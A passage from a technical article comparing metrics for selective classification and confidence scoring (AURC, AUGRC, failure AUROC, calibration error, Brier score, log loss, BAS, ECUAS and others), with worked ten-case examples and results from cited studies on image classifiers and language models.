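Traub and colleagues think AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. They argue that selective risk describes the answers accepted at a chosen threshold, so it suits evaluating one threshold and shouldn't be averaged over many. Generalized risk instead covers every case that enters the system.

"Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" sets five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds. The metric should depend on both the model's accuracy and how well confidence ranks the errors. It should improve when either one improves and the other stays the same. It should judge a ranking by its distance from the perfect order, as AUROC does. It should work with any confidence score, even one that isn't a probability. It should also work with any measure of error, because some outputs, such as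 a slightly misplaced tumour outline, are only partly wrong. In the paper's assessment, AUGRC meets all five requirements. Failure AUROC ignores accuracy, and AURC can improve when the system gets worse.

An example with ten cases shows how AURC can do this. Suppose model C makes two errors, one on its most confident answer and one on its least confident, and model D makes three errors in the middle of its confidence ranking.

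| Model | Ranks of its errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| D | 4, 5, 7 | 70% | 0.48 | 0.242 | 0.155 |

D is less accurate and has a slightly lower AUROC, yet AURC prefers it. AUGRC prefers C.

Traub and colleagues found a real case of this when comparing two systems on the CIFAR-10 photographs. DeepGamblers learns a separate output for its uncertainty. The other system runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and better ranking, but a worse AURC. Only four of its 446 errors were among the most confident 27% of its answers, but those four raised its AURC significantly. (These are the photographs with doubtful labels described in the audit of confident errors above.) Among 13 confidence scores, AURC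 ranked DeepGamblers eighth and the other system fifth, while AUGRC ranked DeepGamblers third and the other system seventh.

Ranking the same 13 scores by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of six image datasets. The rankings held up when the researchers resampled the test data 500 times, so the changes came from the metric rather than chance. But scores with different ranks can differ very little in AUGRC. On SVHN, a set of photographs of digits, nine of the 13 scores had an AUGRC between 3.38 and 3.47 per thousand, and few users would notice the difference between the best and the ninth best.

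#### The case for selective risk

Selective risk, the error rate among the cases the software answers, is the right measure for anyone who receives one of those answers. Suppose software that reads X-rays answers 10% of cases and gets a tenth of those wrong. Its generalized risk, which counts those errors as a share of all cases, is 1%, but a patient who receives a reading faces a 10% risk that it is wrong.

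The criticism that AURC rewards worse systems also depends on how one defines "worse". Correcting an error always lowers AURC, and so does moving an error below a correct answer. The criticism holds only if ranking quality is measured by AUROC. AUROC is the same for errors at ranks 4 and 9 as for errors at ranks 6 and 7, because the total number of correct answers ranked above the errors is the same. An operator who plans to answer only the top five cases would much prefer the errors to be at 6 and 7. AURC is also better for that ranking, at 0.112 compared with 0.131 for errors at 4 and 9, while AUGRC is 0.08 for both.

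Models C and D differ in a similar way. Up to 30% coverage D makes no errors at all, while C has already made one. From 50% coverage upwards, C makes fewer errors. If an operator can choose the best threshold for each model, the penalty L decides which is better:

- At L = 1, C does best by answering nine cases and scores 0.7 points per case. D does best by answering all ten and scores 0.4.
- At L = 9, D can answer its top three cases and score 0.3. C loses points at every coverage, so it does best by answering nothing and scores 0.

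The models tie at L = 5. The model with the better AURC is therefore the right choice when an operator's penalty is heavier than that, and the one with the better AUGRC when it is lighter.

There is still a good argument for AUGRC when costs fall on the whole system. At any given coverage, the score per case is coverage minus (1 + L) times generalized risk. Averaged over all coverages this becomes

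$$\text{average score} = \tfrac{1}{2} - (1+L)\times\text{AUGRC},$$

so AUGRC puts systems in the same order as their average point score, whatever L is. The weak point is the averaging. An operator with L = 9 wouldn't pick a coverage at random, and would normally keep it low, where the most confident errors matter most.

The clearest defence of the older metric comes from research on malicious Android apps. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) compared 16 confidence functions over 30 months of new apps. They chose excess AURC over AUGRC because they were most concerned about high-confidence errors, which pass the detector without an analyst ever seeing them. The choice made little difference to their results, because the two metrics ranked the methods in much the same order, with a rank correlation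 of 0.91.

This is consistent with the changed top threes on the image datasets, since two rankings can agree closely overall and still differ at the top. Reporting both areas takes almost no extra work, because both come from the same sorted list. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports them side by side. If the two areas rank two methods differently, the curves probably cross, and the evaluator should look at where they cross.

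#### Errors that differ in cost

In their usual form, neither area accounts for how serious an error is. Suppose one of A's errors is a missed pneumonia, with a loss of 100, and the other is a false alarm, with a loss of 5. An evaluator can multiply each error's AUGRC weight by its loss and add the results. The total is 6.6 if the missed pneumonia is at rank 4 and the false alarm at rank 9, and 1.8 if their ranks are swapped. The ordinary AUGRC is 0.08 in both cases.

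*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 15,000 questions built on this principle. Language models compared questions four at a time and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. The researchers turned these choices into a harm score for each question. Their metric keeps a model's highest-scoring responses, replaces the rest with abstentions, and averages the resulting value over every possible cutoff. Its weights decrease linearly with rank, as AUGRC's do. Three models that each answered close to 61% of the answerable questions correctly scored 0.748, 0.757 and 0.820 on a scale from 0 to 1.

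However, those scores are a poor measure of how well confidence ranks errors. The researchers couldn't get internal confidence values from most of the models, so in the main comparison every answer had a confidence of 1 and every refusal 0. The differences in score therefore come from which questions the models refused and which they got wrong. Half of the benchmark's questions are ones a model should refuse, which accounts for much of the spread.

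### Comparing different models

Failure AUROC is a fair way to compare two confidence signals on the same set of answers. Phillips and colleagues, for example, compared how entropy and a detector ranked the same answers from one model. But different models make different errors, so the model with the higher AUROC may just make errors that are easier to spot.

Suppose model A also got rank 10 wrong. It would be a strictly worse model, with one more error and the same confidence scores.

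| | Model A | A with rank 10 wrong too |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.625 | 0.81 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.131 | 0.141 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.080 | 0.085 |

Adding an error at the bottom of the confidence ranking, where errors should be, improves both failure AUROC and excess AURC, because the average error then ranks lower. AURC and AUGRC correctly get worse, because the model has made one more error.

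In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) did the same thing to a real image classifier. On a test set of 10,000 images, they counted up to 300 of its least confident correct answers as wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3% and AURC got 38% worse, but failure AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. A researcher who optimised AUROC could therefore raise the score by making the model less accurate.

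They also proved that if two models are equally accurate, one has the lower risk–coverage curve at every coverage if and only if it has the better ROC curve, so AURC and AUROC agree on which model is better. AUGRC always ranks equally accurate models in the same order as failure AUROC, as its formula shows. The metrics can disagree only if the models differ in accuracy or their curves cross.

Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, but it still depends on the model's accuracy. With plenty of data, a confidence score that is pure noise has an excess AURC of about 0.18 on a model with 80% accuracy and 0.05 on a model with 95% accuracy, though it ranks errors equally badly in both. Some researchers still use excess AURC across models because they believe the subtraction removes the effect of accuracy. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that it does not, and report excess AURC next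 to the detector's ordinary performance.

A buyer who wants the better overall system can compare AURC or AUGRC directly between models, as long as both systems faced the same cases. Neither metric can establish which model has the better confidence score, because higher accuracy alone can lower either area. Failure AUROC doesn't fully settle that question either, as the damaged classifier shows. The cleanest way to compare confidence scores is to apply each kind to the same model's answers.

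### Ties, conventions and sample size

Published areas are not always comparable, even for the same model, because researchers calculate them differently. The AUGRC of 0.08 comes from joining the points with straight lines, which makes an error at rank 1 count 1.73 times as much as one at rank 5. Averaging the generalized-risk column gives 0.09 and lowers that ratio to 1.67. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows that the average exceeds the straight-line area by the error rate divided by 2N, where N is the number of cases. This can change which model scores better when their accuracies differ. The difference is 0.01 with these ten cases and negligible with 10,000. Zhou and colleagues study two AURC estimators that also agree as the number of cases grows, but on these ten cases one gives 0.131 and the other 0.121.

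Ties can distort the scores much more. Suppose a model gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.80 and a program leaves them in the order they appear in the file. With two errors, AURC could be anywhere from 0.031 to 0.486, depending only on that order. Averaging over all orders of the tied cases fixes this. Here it gives an AURC of 0.2 and an AUGRC of 0.1, the scores for random ranking. Ties are common with language models that output their confidence in round numbers.

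AURC also depends on the range of coverages it is computed over. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published AURC whose range wasn't stated. Two signals had the same published value, which would make sense if the area stopped at 73.7% coverage. But the published score for a perfect ordering was 0.068, and it should have been about 0.01 over that shorter range. The reproduction had to report the area over both the full range and the shorter one.

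Choosing a winner by AUGRC can also take many labelled cases. Comparing two models on accuracy requires labels only where their answers differ. For AUGRC, a case on which both models give the same wrong answer still matters if one of them ranks it higher. In Kuboyama's 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling only the disagreements settled every comparison of accuracy but none of AUGRC. For image classifiers with 10,000 test cases, finding the best confidence score took 68% to 91% of the labels, or 50% to 67% if any score within 0.0005 of the best was acceptable.

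That is a demanding standard, because the winner must stay the same whatever the missing labels are. With far less work, a random sample can give an estimate with a margin of error. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust small AUGRC differences on partly labelled data.

### When one point says more than the area

At any single coverage, selective risk and generalized risk rank systems in the same order, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. An evaluator who knows the coverage can therefore ignore the dispute about weighting. The hospital whose radiologists can read 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays will run its software at 70% coverage. At that coverage, model C is wrong on one of its seven answers and model D on three of seven, so the hospital should choose C, regardless of D's excellent results at 30% coverage.

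A method can have a better area and still do worse at the coverage that matters. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an experiment in which one method had the better area because it missed fewer critical cases at coverages of 50% to 70%, but did worse at 80%. A hospital planning to run at 80% would have chosen the worse method if it had relied on the area. If the evaluator knows only the range of likely coverages, such as 60% to 80%, Traub and colleagues suggest taking the area over that range.

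An evaluation can fix the error rate instead of the coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports both the area under the curve and the share of cases the system can answer at a target error rate. That share is easier to act on, because a laboratory can see how many spectra it would still have to identify by hand.

For malware detection, Herzog and colleagues measure what share of a month's errors falls among the 400 least certain apps, since analysts can label 400 a month. They also measure how withholding uncertain predictions changes the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malware it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The two measures ranked the methods quite differently. Withholding lowered F1 for most detectors because it removed correct malware detections faster than it removed errors. The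 operator couldn't have learned this from a good area under the curve.

Before comparing confidence scores, an evaluator can check whether the target accuracy is possible at the planned coverage. If a model is right on a fraction p of all cases and answers a fraction c, its accuracy on the answered cases can't exceed p/c, since there are no more correct answers to select. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to the diagnosis of very rare diseases. One model with 32 billion parameters named the right disease first in only 4.3% of cases. Its failure AUROC was high, at 0.90, but even a perfect ranking couldn't raise its accuracy above 43% if it answered 10% of cases. Using its own stated confidence, it reached 16% accuracy at 16% coverage.

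The formula implies that such a model's AUGRC would be about 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5, so the area does show that the system is poor. The limit is more useful because it shows that a clinic would need a more accurate model, not just a better confidence score, to reach 50% accuracy at 10% coverage.

Ties can also leave an operator without a usable threshold. Jiang and colleagues tested Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use to rank candidate genes, and tried to select the most certain 10% of very rare cases by the top candidate's score. So many cases shared the same score that the 10% cutoff fell inside a tie, and accuracy in the selected group ranged from 0% to 4.3% depending on how the tie was broken. Selecting by the gap between the first and second candidates' scores gave 29.0% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for all cases.

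## Scoring the confidence a model states

Models A and B score the same on metrics that use only the order of the cases, even though A gave the rank-4 error a confidence of 0.80 and B gave it 0.99. The confidence values matter a great deal if callers will set their own thresholds, or if people take 0.99 to mean that one such answer in a hundred is wrong.

### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

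$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin b. The result depends on the bins, as the ten cases show.

| Bins | A's ECE | B's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One bin of ten cases | 0.075 | 0.027 |
| Two bins of five | 0.125 | 0.173 |
| Ten bins of one | 0.345 | 0.335 |

With a single bin, B's overconfidence on the top four cases cancels its underconfidence on the rest, and B looks better calibrated than A. With two bins A looks better, and with ten bins B does again. Thousands of cases would give steadier results, but the highest-confidence bin would still contain few errors.

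A low ECE is also easy to get. The uninformative model that states 0.80 for all ten cases has an ECE of zero. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) found a real example when they compared ways of estimating whether an AI agent had completed its task, using about 2,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. One method took its confidence from the probability that another language model gave to the agent's final action. It looked well calibrated but separated successful runs from failed ones hardly better than chance.

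### Brier score and log loss

Two older scores avoid bins by scoring each answer separately. If s is the stated confidence, the *Brier score* is the squared distance between s and the outcome, which is (1 − s)² for a correct answer and s² for a wrong one. The *log loss* is −ln s for a correct answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. The evaluator averages either score over all the cases, and lower is better.

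The Brier score and log loss are both *proper scoring rules*, which means a system gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates this with a probability of 0.7. Stating 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while stating 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. For log loss the figures are 0.61 at 0.7, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. ECE is not proper, since a model that is right 80% of the time can state 0.80 for every answer without worsening its ECE, even if it can tell which answers are doubtful.

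The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident errors. When the confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the Brier score rises only from 0.98 to almost 1, while the log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The log loss grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1.

### Averaging over every threshold

Neither formula includes abstention, so it isn't obvious what a Brier score of 0.17 means for someone deciding whether to use an answer. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) starts from that decision. Its Behavioral Alignment Score is the average number of points a system would earn if its users' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

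An answer with confidence s counts at every threshold t from 0 up to s and earns nothing above that. A correct answer earns 1 point over a range of length s, for a total of s. A wrong answer loses the penalty that matches each threshold, L = t/(1 − t), which brings its total to

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s).$$

A wrong answer at 0.91 scores −1.50 and one at 0.99 scores −3.62. Users with thresholds between 0.91 and 0.99 would reject the first and act on the second, and they lose the most from an error, with penalties from about 10 to 99 points. The best reason to make the penalty rise with confidence is that more of the users trying to avoid errors will act on a more confident one.

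At a fixed threshold this reason disappears, so BAS suits a system whose threshold is unknown or varies between users.

BAS is also proper, meaning that the expected score is highest when the stated confidence s equals the probability p that the answer is correct. The expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), and its slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above it. At p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.34, stating 0.5 gives 0.29 and stating 0.9 gives 0.21, so overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected score more than understating it by 0.2. Stating 0.99 gives −0.39, which is worse than never answering.

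The table gives all three scores for the ten cases, with a third model that gives the same answers and always states 0.80.

| | A | B | Always 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAS (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.233 | 0.478 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.197 | 0.160 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.501 | 0.769 | 0.500 |

A does better than B on every score, almost entirely because of the rank-4 error. That error scores −0.81 for A and −3.62 for B. This difference lowers B's average by 0.28, while B's near-certainty on its three best answers raises it by only 0.03.

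Spreading the thresholds evenly is a strong assumption. Half of them are below 0.5, where the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than the reward for a correct one, and no hospital would use such a threshold. But the low thresholds add little to the loss from confident errors. When a model makes an error with 0.99 confidence, about 61% of the loss comes from thresholds above 0.9 and only 5% from those below 0.5.

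Wu and colleagues also let the evaluator weight the thresholds unevenly, and prove that reporting confidence truthfully remains the best strategy under any positive weighting. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok-3 with two weightings that favour high thresholds. The heavier one lowered GPT-4o's score on mathematics problems from −5.06 to −13.61. The order of the three models stayed the same on every task.

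### Rejection costs and the ceiling on the penalty

Estienne and colleagues derived a wider family of scores, called ECUAS<sub>n</sub>, from Chow's costs, which are 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The user rejects an answer at every c below 1 − s, where s is the model's stated confidence, and accepts it at every c above that.

To combine these costs into one number, they weight each rejection cost by (n + 1)c<sup>n−1</sup>, where the evaluator picks n. If a question has many possible answers, so that confidence can fall close to zero, adding up the weighted costs gives

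$$\text{ECUAS}_n = (1-s)^{n+1} + \frac{n+1}{n}\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong}] \qquad (n>0),$$

$$\text{ECUAS}_0 = (1-s) - \ln(1-s)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong}],$$

averaged over the cases. Lower is better.

BAS equals 1 − ECUAS<sub>0</sub>, because subtracting ECUAS<sub>0</sub> from 1 leaves s for a correct answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. With n = 1, the penalty is (1 − s)² for a correct answer and (1 − s)² + 2s = 1 + s² for a wrong one, so ECUAS<sub>1</sub> is the Brier score plus the error rate. For A it is 0.166 + 0.2 = 0.366, and for B it is 0.397.

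BAS and ECUAS<sub>1</sub> both weight every threshold equally, but BAS averages points and ECUAS<sub>1</sub> averages Chow's costs. At a rejection cost of c, the points equal 1 − cost/c, so an even average of points gives each of Chow's costs a weight of 1/c, which becomes very large when c is small. As a result, BAS has no limit on the penalty for an error made with full confidence. ECUAS<sub>n</sub> limits that penalty to (n + 1)/n for any n above 0, which is 2 for n = 1. As n grows, the limit approaches 1 and the score approaches the plain error rate.

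The link to BAS is slightly weaker when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so Estienne and colleagues leave out rejection costs above 0.5, but BAS includes the corresponding thresholds. The difference is negligible with more than about 16 possible answers.

#### The weights behind the Brier score and log loss

The older scores are also averages over thresholds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes Mark Schervish's 1989 theorem that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of the penalties for decisions made at different thresholds. At threshold t, the penalty is t for acting on a wrong answer and 1 − t for withholding a correct one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss weights them by 1/(t(1 − t)).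 On the same scale, ECUAS<sub>0</sub> weights them by 1/(1 − t) and adds 1 for each error.

| Score | Weight on threshold t | Wrong at 0.91 | Wrong at 0.99 | Highest penalty | Correct at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| ECUAS<sub>1</sub> | 2, plus 1 per error | 1.83 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.98 |
| ECUAS<sub>0</sub> (1 − BAS) | 1/(1 − t), plus 1 per error | 2.50 | 4.62 | none | 0.99 |
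| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 2.41 | 4.61 | none | 4.61 |

Schervish's theorem shows that the Brier score and log loss can be derived from decisions, as BAS can, but with different weights. Wu and colleagues list such a derivation as something BAS has and the older scores lack. The main difference between BAS and log loss is in the last column. If a model states 0.01 for a correct answer, log loss penalizes this as heavily as a wrong answer at 0.99, while BAS counts it as one correct answer lost.

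In an example from Wu and colleagues, two models have the same log loss (1.23) and the same Brier score (0.25) on four questions. The first gave a correct answer a confidence of 0.01, and the second gave a wrong answer 0.99. BAS is 0.22 for the first model and −0.46 for the second, so it is more useful than the other two scores to anyone worried about confident errors.

The plain Brier score and log loss have another weakness for comparing models. A model that gets every question wrong and states zero confidence each time has a perfect score on both. Estienne and colleagues therefore warn against comparing systems on confidence alone unless the systems gave identical answers. Their family of scores fixes this by adding 1 for each error. The model that is always wrong with zero confidence then gets an ECUAS of 1, or a BAS of 0, the same as a system that never answers.

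An evaluator can also weight thresholds unevenly while keeping the penalty bounded. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares log loss and the Brier score with a bounded score that weights thresholds in proportion to t(1 − t)³, and presents it as a way to stress overconfident predictions of success. That weighting peaks at a threshold of 0.25 and almost vanishes above 0.9. With the decision costs used here, the penalty for an error at 0.99 confidence would be less than 0.1% larger than for one at 0.91. The score might suit an agent that should ask for help early, but it is poor at finding errors that pass a strict threshold.

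### An answer stated at 100%

An unbounded score has a practical problem, because language models often say they are 100% confident. If such an answer is wrong, ln(1 − s) is minus infinity, and that one error makes the score for the whole test minus infinity.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by lowering any confidence above 0.9999 to 0.9999, so an error stated with confidence 1 scores −8.21. An overconfident model's score depends largely on this limit. If B had stated 1 instead of 0.99 for its rank-4 error, its BAS would fall from 0.233 to −0.226 with the 0.9999 limit, and to −0.687 with a limit of 0.999999.

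Such a limit is easier to choose if it corresponds to a user's error penalty. Stopping at 0.9999 includes users whose penalty for a wrong answer is up to 9,999 times the reward for a correct one. If nobody who will use the system has a penalty above 99, the evaluator can stop at 0.99, and an error stated with certainty then scores −3.62. Another option is ECUAS<sub>n</sub> with a small n. At n = 0.1, the penalty for an error is 2.4 at a stated confidence of 0.91 and 4.1 at 0.99. These values are close to those of the unbounded version, but the penalty never exceeds 11.

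A single case can still change the score a lot. On a test of 1,000 questions with the limit at 0.9999, one fully confident error cancels about eight fully confident correct answers. Rechecking the labels of the most confident errors is therefore especially important. It also helps to report how many errors had a confidence above 0.99 and to recompute the score without the worst few.

The score also depends on how a model words its confidence. With the limit at 0.9999, a model that writes "99%" for a wrong answer loses 4.6 fewer points than one that writes "100%". This is a real improvement only if some callers set thresholds above 0.99.

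### What the scores show on language models

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, all now out of date, to answer questions and state their confidence. The questions came from SimpleQA (short facts), MedQA (medical exams) and AIME (a mathematics competition).

The same twelve models all had a positive BAS on MedQA, between 0.39 and 0.76. On SimpleQA they all scored below zero, so a user with a random threshold would have done better to ignore them. Accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the loss. GPT-oss got 12.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and scored −0.66, while Llama 3.3 got 19.4% right and scored −2.97. On AIME, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and scored −5.06, while Mistral Small got 5.0% right and scored −1.68.

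The clearest case for BAS is a comparison of Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium on SimpleQA.

| | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| ECE | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| AURC | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BAS | −2.97 | −1.26 |

The models are practically the same on the first three measures. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1, which hardly affects ECE and doesn't affect AURC unless it changes how the answers rank by confidence. This difference would matter to a buyer whose users set high confidence thresholds.

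The direction of the gap means more than its size, because the size depends on where the limit is set. If the gap came entirely from wrong answers for which Llama stated 1 and Mistral 0.90, such answers on a quarter of the questions would be enough to produce it. With the limit at 0.99 instead of 0.9999, the same answers would produce a gap of about 0.55 instead of 1.7.

BAS and log loss agreed closely across all the models and tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to nearly all the models' errors being in one direction. Models that are far too confident lose most of their points through the term ln(1 − s), which both scores include. An evaluator who already reports log loss for a typical language model would therefore learn little more from BAS, except how the model compares with never answering. The two scores would differ more on a model trained to be cautious.

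King and colleagues also evaluated their agents with several scores. Their own method splits the claim "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims, has a language model estimate the probability of each, and multiplies the estimates. It had the best ECE, Brier score and BAS on all three benchmarks, so all three scores ranked the same method first.

#### Asking for three candidates

How the evaluator asks for confidence can change the score more than switching models does. In the main test, Wu and colleagues asked the model for one answer and a number for its confidence. They also tested a version that asked for three candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1, and kept the most likely answer.

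| BAS on SimpleQA | One answer | Three candidates | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.001 |
| GPT-oss | −0.66 | −0.22 | −0.000 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.50 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.3 | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.004 |

Accuracy and AURC barely changed, so the models were no better at answering or at ranking their answers. They stated lower confidence, probably because they had to leave some probability for the alternatives. Asking a model to review its candidates afterwards made the score worse again for all five models.

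A BAS computed from stated confidence therefore measures the model and the prompt together. Lei and colleagues left stated confidence out of their main comparison of 20 models partly for this reason, saying that it adds variability and interferes with the models' behaviour. An evaluator who uses stated confidence should test the exact prompt that the finished system will use.

#### Recalibration

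The last column of the table shows the effect of *recalibration*, which replaces each stated confidence with a value learned from marked examples. Wu and colleagues used isotonic regression, a method that finds the best-fitting values without reversing the order of any two confidences. They fitted it on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on another 1,000. ECE, which had been between 61% and 89%, fell to 6% or less. For GPT-oss, fitting on 50 marked questions worked about as well as fitting on 1,000, but 10 were too few.

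Yet recalibration raised Llama's BAS only to about zero (0.024). Llama would have scored almost the same, 0.194 + 0.806 × ln 0.806 = 0.020, if it had given the same answers and stated its accuracy, 0.194, as its confidence in every one. If its confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, its BAS would have equalled its accuracy. Recalibration removed the harm done by overconfidence, but Llama's stated confidence contained almost no information about which answers were right, and recalibration can't add any. In use, the recalibrated model would abstain nearly all the time.

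#### When the weighting changes the winner

Changing n reversed the ranking of three confidence signals for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the TriviaQA questions that Estienne and colleagues marked by hand.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Error rate | ECUAS<sub>0</sub> | ECUAS<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 6.4% | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| True-or-false check | 6.4% | 0.449 | 0.117 |
| Stated confidence | 5.9% | 0.503 | 0.113 |

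Stated confidence is the best of the three when the penalty is capped and the worst when it isn't. The model made slightly fewer errors when it stated its confidence, but it must have been nearly certain of many of them. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where acting on a confident error would have severe consequences, which makes token probability the clear choice in those cases. However, the evidence is limited, because there were fewer than 30 errors and, with confidence limited to 0.9999, each certain error would add 0.02 to ECUAS<sub>0</sub>.

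The same reversal occurred with image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a large network called VGG19 made fewer errors than ResNet20, a network a hundredth of its size, but VGG19 was overconfident. ResNet20 had the better ECUAS<sub>0</sub> and VGG19 the better ECUAS<sub>1</sub>. (These figures are relative to a naive system that always reports how common each class is, which scores 1.)

On that relative scale, the score can also show that a system is useless. A GPT-2 model that sorted news stories scored 0.81 on log loss computed over all its class probabilities, clearly better than the naive system. But its ECUAS<sub>0</sub> was 1.005, so for somebody deciding whether to accept its answers at a range of rejection costs, the model was no more useful than knowing how common each kind of story is. Recalibration lowered its ECUAS<sub>0</sub> to 0.71.

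AURC does not measure most of the effect of recalibration. For VGG19 on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, recalibration cut ECUAS<sub>0</sub> from 0.97 to 0.50, while AURC got slightly worse, rising from 0.082 to 0.092.

### Two scores that reward exaggeration

A score can penalise confident errors and still encourage overconfidence. Two proposals from 2025 do this, one by accident and the other on purpose.

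Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025) propose *Confidence-Weighted Selective Accuracy* (CWSA) in *Trust, or Don't Predict*. Each answer with confidence s above the threshold t gets a weight of (s − t)/(1 − t), which rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at full confidence. The evaluator adds the weight for a correct answer, subtracts it for a wrong one, and averages over the accepted answers, so more confident errors lower the score more.

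But the reward for confident correct answers rises just as fast as the penalty for confident errors. If an answer has probability p of being correct, it contributes (2p − 1) × (s − t)/(1 − t) on average. For any p above 0.5, this grows with s, so CWSA is not a proper scoring rule, and a system that believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct gets the highest expected score by stating 100%.

On the ten cases, CWSA favours B over A at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At t = 0.9, B scores 0.51 and A scores 0.25, although B loses 0.6 points per case at the matching penalty of 9 and A gains 0.2.

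The paper's own simulations have the same problem. Shahnazari and colleagues simulated one model they call calibrated and one they call overconfident. They state that better calibration should raise the score, but the overconfident model has the higher CWSA at every threshold they list from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Threshold | "Calibrated" model | "Overconfident" model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.797 |
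| 0.70 | 0.592 | 0.758 |
| 0.90 | 0.320 | 0.494 |

They argue that CWSA exposes the overconfident model because its score falls as the threshold rises. The other model's score also falls, and proportionally faster up to a threshold of 0.9. The names are also misleading, because the "overconfident" model is right 94% of the time and states confidence between 0.9 and 1, so its ECE is only 0.007, against 0.13 for the "calibrated" one. The "calibrated" model is better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence, a valuable ability that CWSA fails to reward at these thresholds.

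Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, is concerned with where a model puts the rest of its probability. Suppose two models each give the correct option 40%. One spreads nearly all of the remaining 60% over wrong options, and the other puts 39% on "I don't know". Burns's *Distributional Correctness Score* tells them apart:

$$\text{DCS} = (l_c\,p_{\text{correct}} - l_w\,p_{\text{wrong}})\,(1 - p_{\text{IDK}}),$$

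where l<sub>c</sub> and l<sub>w</sub> set the reward and the penalty, and p<sub>IDK</sub> is the probability of "I don't know". With both set to 1, the first model scores −0.19 and the second 0.12.

This rule doesn't reward a model for reporting its true probabilities either. Suppose a model assigns 70% to one of two options. Reporting 70% and 30% scores 0.16 on average, while reporting 100% scores 0.40. If its most likely option is below 50%, it scores best by putting everything on "I don't know". In general, a model maximises its expected score by putting all its probability on its most likely option when that option's probability is above l<sub>w</sub>/(l<sub>c</sub> + l<sub>w</sub>), and on "I don't know" when it is below. A fixed error penalty of L = l<sub>w</sub>/l<sub>c</sub> gives the same threshold.

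Burns accepts this and calls the score "intentionally not a proper scoring rule", arguing that a test question has a definite answer, so it makes no sense to ask how often each option is correct. But the probability describes what the model knows, not the question. If a model gives a thousand answers at 70% confidence, an evaluator can count how many are correct, and a caller who sets a confidence threshold relies on that count.

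Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks, and on six of them every model had a DCS below zero. This is partly due to the number of options. A model that knows nothing and spreads its probability evenly scores 0 with two options and −0.5 with four. All six models scored slightly above zero on two-option tests such as COPA and PIQA, even though two of the Llama models got none of the COPA or PIQA questions right by ordinary marking. DCS can still show whether an unsure model puts probability on "I don't know" or on wrong answers, but it shouldn't be used to judge whether stated confidence is trustworthy.

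### When the threshold will come from data

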